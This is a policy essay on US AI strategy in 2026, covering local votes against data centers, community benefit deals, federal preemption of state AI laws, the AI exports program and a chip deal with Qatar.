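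Developers may also run out of easy alternatives. Texas has halted new data center connections and will soon have a governor who has called for a moratorium. Florida had one of the five full bans that voters approved in November. Building on old industrial land doesn't always avoid opposition. In Janesville, Wisconsin, an $8 billion, 800 MW plan for a former General Motors factory prompted an initiative to require voter approval of such projects, according to Ballotpedia News. Through 2026, local refusals probably moved and delayed more computing capacity than they prevented. They would start to limit the national total if several large states paused approvals at once.

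### What money can settle

Energy Secretary Chris Wright told an Amazon Web Services conference that "there's nothing wrong" with data center critics and that he wanted to win their "hearts and minds" (Combs, *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*, 2026). This was a considerable concession, since he had spent the previous year trying to get data centers connected faster. Dorsey and Wagoner, by contrast, attribute part of the opposition to foreign state media. Residents have plenty of local reasons to object, though propaganda may have some influence.

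Some of those objections are about money. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same officials close schools for lack of funds while "giving billions to data centers." A smaller tax break or a guaranteed payment to schools would answer that complaint. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs. A host town can't settle that complaint alone, because PJM's customers in other towns and states also pay the higher capacity prices but get no share of the property tax.

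Developers can reduce noise, water use and pollution by spending money on the site itself. Quieter fans, a closed cooling loop and batteries in place of some diesel generators may help the nearest neighbors more than a new park across town. Mahoney reports that Black environmental organizers had fought over pollution for years before these votes. People who live near other polluting sites have good reason to care more about total emissions than about a community fund.

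Other residents object to how officials made the decision. Lorie Blankenship, who leads a group opposed to the Trenton project, accused officials of a lack of transparency and wrote that residents should have vetted and approved the facility. Payments after the decision can't meet that demand, but a developer could partly meet it by publishing the expected water use, noise and tax terms before the council votes, at the risk of attracting opposition sooner.

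New York is trying to organize this kind of bargaining. Hochul's order calls for a framework to help towns negotiate a *community benefit agreement*, a contract in which a developer promises benefits such as local hiring, infrastructure or payments into a community fund. Towns keep their power to refuse. The legislature's bill would go further by requiring some large data centers to fund programs in their host communities. A legal minimum would help small towns that can't afford experienced negotiators, but residents may see a mandatory payment as a tax rather than a reason to welcome a particular data center.

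The November votes are an imperfect test of whether benefits persuade people to accept data centers. Bans made up 17 of the 27 restrictions that passed, which suggests that many voters wanted to refuse large data centers rather than get better terms. But a ballot that offers only a ban or no ban can't measure how many people would accept a data center that cut their property taxes in half. Port Washington's voters were offered an option closer to bargaining and chose it.

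Kratsios's advice is therefore most useful before a town has voted, while the council can still approve a data center in exchange for money, quieter equipment or a cap on water use. Once a charter forbids any data center above 25 MW, the council can't approve a larger one, and a developer with a better offer has to win another referendum or, like Prologis, go to court.

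## The rest of the strategy: one national AI law and exports

The White House has mostly left towns and developers to settle disputes over data centers, but it has fought state legislatures over laws on AI itself. At CES, Kratsios promised a national framework to replace those laws and said he wanted other countries to adopt American AI. Neither goal would increase the US electricity supply. A national law would mainly change what AI companies may build and sell. Exports could ease a shortage of data centers with power, because chips installed abroad don't use American electricity, but they could also worsen a shortage of chips.

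### The case against differing state laws

Kratsios argues that a single federal rule would be better than different AI rules in each state, because complying with all of them costs small firms the most. Trump had made the same case in his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and is especially hard on startups.

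State laws differ less than that suggests, because legislatures copy one another. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described an Illinois bill that borrowed from laws in California and New York. All three require developers of large advanced models to have plans for preventing catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack or a large-scale hack, so a developer that already complied in California would have done much of the work needed to comply in Illinois. But Illinois legislators also wanted an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their plans, and additions like this become a burden if many states make them.

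The point about small firms holds for laws that apply to companies of every size. In a hypothetical case where each of 20 states requires $20,000 of legal work a year, the $400,000 total would be 20 percent of revenue for a startup with $2 million in sales, but 0.002 percent for a company with $20 billion.

However, the laws on catastrophic risk don't apply to many startups, because those startups don't develop the largest models. Companies with enough money to train such models can also pay lawyers to help them comply. Kratsios's argument is stronger for laws on ordinary business uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, though a legislature could also help small firms by exempting them.

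Trump's order also objects to a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination," which Trump said might force AI models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. This complaint has nothing to do with differences among states, because the fault, if it is one, would be just as bad if all fifty states had the same law.

Even if both premises are true, a single federal rule is better only if the rule is good, and Congress had not passed any such rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws. SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) reports that a later attempt to limit state laws through the annual defense bill also failed. Without a federal substitute, blocking state laws would leave residents with less protection than they have now.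 State legislators were meanwhile working on how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI.

A better argument for a national law is that one large state can in effect make rules for the others. If a developer finds it too expensive to train a separate model for California, users in Texas get a model built to California's rules, even though Texans had no vote on them. This applies more to the largest developers than to startups, and it would justify preempting state laws only if they were replaced by a federal standard that voters in both states could influence.

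### What the December 2025 order does

Trump's order directed federal officials to pressure the states while he sought a law from Congress. The order doesn't void any state laws, though some reports implied it did, because a president can't repeal them. Congress can override state laws by legislating on the same subject, and courts can strike them down.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying the laws it considered "onerous" and those the task force should look at.

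As far as federal law allows, the order bars states with onerous AI laws from receiving a federal broadband program's remaining "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building the networks. Trump also told other agencies to consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. A state might have to refrain from passing a conflicting AI law or, if it already has one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

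The threat to funding could work without a lawsuit, because a legislature may drop a bill to protect a grant. It is also open to legal challenge, since Congress controls federal spending and courts expect Congress to set out clearly what states must do to receive the money.

The Federal Communications Commission was also told to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission was told to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers.

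The order did little to discourage state legislators in its first six months. ABC News's June report found no indication that the White House had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money from one. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, said legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some with Republican sponsors. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously. By October the Colorado law was being contested in court, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* called it the test case for the conflict between the states and Washington.

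One section of the order directed Kratsios and Sacks to draft the national law that Kratsios mentioned at CES. It barred them from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms." They could still propose faster permits for construction in general, but not a special override for data centers.

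So four weeks before Kratsios said that the biggest challenge was local, Trump had told him to leave most of it alone. That makes political sense, because many of the towns that object to data centers vote Republican, and a federal override of their zoning would have angered them more than a rule about chatbots. But the administration used its strongest legal threats against laws on AI models, such as Colorado's, which don't stop anyone from building a data center. Without those laws, startups would still have to rent computers from companies that are waiting for power.

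### The framework of March 2026

The White House published its four-page legislative proposal, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 20 March 2026. It makes more than two dozen recommendations in seven sections. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an explainer from Georgetown University's technology and security research center, CSET, notes that the proposal calls on Congress to legislate, whereas earlier documents such as the AI Action Plan set out a strategy.

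The recommendations are not binding, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) explain in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They cover child safety, free speech, community protections, worker training and "targeted" preemption of state laws. The White House also warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability, meaning legal responsibility with no clear limit for what an AI system does. Developers would welcome both warnings, but people harmed by an AI product might not, because limits on liability can leave them without compensation.

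DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists faster data center construction and protecting consumers from higher energy rates among the framework's topics. The infrastructure part of the framework has come closest to becoming law. The permitting act of December 2026 has similar aims, although it came from separate negotiations.

The proposal for one national AI law made no progress in 2026. The most similar bill in Congress was a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. It would require the developers of the largest models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. In return, it would block state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported an AI safety group's objection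 that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Three years is a sensible compromise in theory. States would get their powers back if the federal rules proved too weak, so Congress would have a reason to improve them before the deadline. But states would lose those powers while AI was changing very quickly, and some Democrats opposed the bill for that reason. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI bill had enough support to advance. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating another bill and had not released its text.

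Trump made a deal harder to reach that month. He called warnings about the dangers of AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Anyone who wants Congress to override state laws has to offer a federal standard in exchange, but Trump was telling Congress that no new standard was needed. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. She wants strong federal rules and independent testing of AI systems.

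Her position will matter more in 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith note that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). They expect state laws to keep differing but think a federal standard has become more likely. If it passes, Kratsios may get his single national rule, but with more regulation than he wanted.

### The American AI Exports Program

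Trump ordered the exports program on the day he released the AI Action Plan. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, each "full-stack" package includes chips and servers, AI models, cybersecurity, systems for preparing data, and services such as cloud computing. Companies form a consortium in which each member supplies part of the package.

The Commerce Department launched the program in October 2025 and accepted proposals from April to June 2026. It received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, according to the news agency IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials worried that Commerce and the State Department had too few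 staff to do the work.

On 16 November the department named its first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, and several lead more than one. American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign customers as a "menu" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The "SI" in the program's new name follows Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence." The packages get help from American officials in talks with foreign governments, faster export license reviews, and priority when Commerce refers projects to federal lenders.

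This is less than the administration first seemed to offer. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) described plans to give accepted companies federal loans and government investment. A referral may still lead to a loan, but the lender decides whether to make it.

No sale under the program had become public by early December, less than three weeks after the first designations. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) stresses that selection gives a consortium access to government support, not an export contract. On 30 November, Commerce opened a second route for companies with a specific foreign deal in view. They need to supply only the parts the customer wants, which should suit smaller companies that can't organize a full package.

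Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the program could become a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. They want the government to use it as economic statecraft, choosing deals that advance American foreign policy. The first list gives their warning some support. Salesforce says governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology, so it plainly could sell abroad without the program. The program's value lies in sales that American companies would otherwise lose, for instance to a Chinese competitor offering a state loan. Counting all sales by the 33 consortia would greatly exaggerate its effect.

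### Chips for Qatar

The clearest recent export figures come from a deal outside the program. On 23 November the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Qatar's national AI company may receive up to 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 would go to data centers in Qatar run by American companies. The deal sets rules for who may enter the buildings, who may use the chips remotely and how operators check their customers' identities.

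Whether exporting chips hurts American companies that are short of computing capacity depends on what is scarcest at home. The invented firm with 1.5 GW of chips and 1.0 GW of powered buildings could install its 0.5 GW of surplus chips abroad without losing any capacity in the US. If it had 1.0 GW of chips and 1.5 GW of powered buildings, every chip it exported would be one it could have used in an American data center.

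Exports are therefore easiest to defend if Kratsios is right that infrastructure is the main constraint. But the shortage of memory for AI chips, which Epoch AI expected to last through 2027, weakens the case for them. Until the shortage ends, a chip sent to Qatar is probably one that a US buyer wanted, though that buyer might not have had anywhere to run it.

Supporters of exports can reply that foreign sites bring their own power. Qatar is one of the world's largest exporters of natural gas and can burn some of it to run a data center. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, counting its server and cooling, the whole deal would require

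300,000 × 2 kW = 600,000 kW = 0.6 GW.

None of that would need a grid connection, a transmission line or a county's consent in the United States. An American company facing a wait of several years at home could open sooner in Qatar and serve many of the same customers from there.

The reply is good but incomplete. Gas turbines and transformers are sold on a world market, so a power plant in Qatar can lengthen the wait for one in Texas. A foreign government also controls the land and could cut off the power in a dispute. And the host country gets the construction work and tax revenue, two of the benefits Kratsios wants American communities to see. Still, 0.6 GW is only about 2 percent of the world's 30 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2025. This deal alone won't cause an American chip shortage or relieve a power shortage, though many deals of the same size could do either.

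Commerce restricted some exports in the same month that it promoted others. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule due for publication on 19 November, its Bureau of Industry and Security closed a gap in export controls that had let Chinese companies rent time abroad on advanced American chips they couldn't buy. The rule requires exporters to check whether a foreign data center supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

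The bureau also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of smuggling. American companies can ship chips to their own data centers in those countries without a license if they report on them. The rule is compatible with the exports program, since the administration wants as many countries as possible to use American AI and China to get as little computing from it as possible. But some of the countries covered by the rule are also promising customers, and a buyer in Malaysia may wonder how dependable an American supplier will be.

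### What it would mean to win

In the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt argued that the United States will keep its lead in AI only if it can sell its systems to allies. When the department invited proposals, he said it hoped the next generation of AI infrastructure would run on "American technology, standards, and values" (Commerce Department). Kratsios likewise said at Davos that adoption mattered most, and under this strategy the United States wins if most of the world uses American AI.

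Others use the same word to mean having the most capable models or the most computing capacity. The difference matters in practice because a policy that helps by one measure can hurt by another.

| What winning means | Effect of sending chips to Qatar | Need for new power in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the world uses American AI | Helps | Moderate, since foreign sites can serve foreign users |
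| American companies have the most capable models | Small, unless the chips would have trained a leading model | High, if companies train their models at home |
| The most compute is on American soil | Hurts | Very high |
| American companies control the most compute | Helps if American companies run the chips | Moderate |

The United States had far more AI computing power within its borders than China when Kratsios took office. Epoch AI surveyed AI supercomputers and found that about 75 percent of the computing performance it had traced was in the United States in March 2025, and about 15 percent was in China. The survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, so the true American share may be lower, though it would have to be much lower to put China ahead.

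Successful exports leave the United States with a smaller share of the world's compute than it would have if the same hardware stayed home. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, 75 of them in the United States, and American companies make 20 more. If all 20 stay home, the American share rises to 95 of 120, or 79 percent. If 5 go abroad, the share stays at 75 percent. The world uses the same amount of American technology in both cases, so an official who measures success by worldwide use should be content with either. An official who wants the compute on American soil should want to keep the 5 units and build more power plants for them.

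Kratsios's emphasis on infrastructure at CES fits the second official's view better. A shortage of power in Virginia matters less if the aim is foreign adoption, because an American company can serve a customer in Asia from a data center there. Domestic power matters more for training the most advanced models, which developers and the government have security reasons to keep in the United States.

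Some critics reject the idea of an AI race altogether. A race has a finish line, and it is hard to say what that would be for a technology that companies keep improving. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race encourages developers to neglect safety and makes cooperation between countries harder. House Speaker Mike Johnson used the race argument in September 2026, when he rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China," Roll Call reported.

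If AI systems became able to improve their successors with little human help, the first country to have such systems might pull so far ahead that no other could catch up. That possibility makes the capability of the best models far more important than the number of foreign customers, so it gives little support to a strategy built on exports. It also makes neglecting safety more dangerous, since the leading country would be the first to rely on systems that nobody had learned to control.

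In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained most from earlier technologies by spreading them through their own economies over decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead in part because it had many engineers who could put new machine tools to use across its industries. If AI follows that pattern, Kratsios is right to care more about adoption than about which model tops the rankings. But the adoption that matters would be in American hospitals, factories and offices, and an export license for Qatar or a place on the Commerce Department's menu would do little to increase it.
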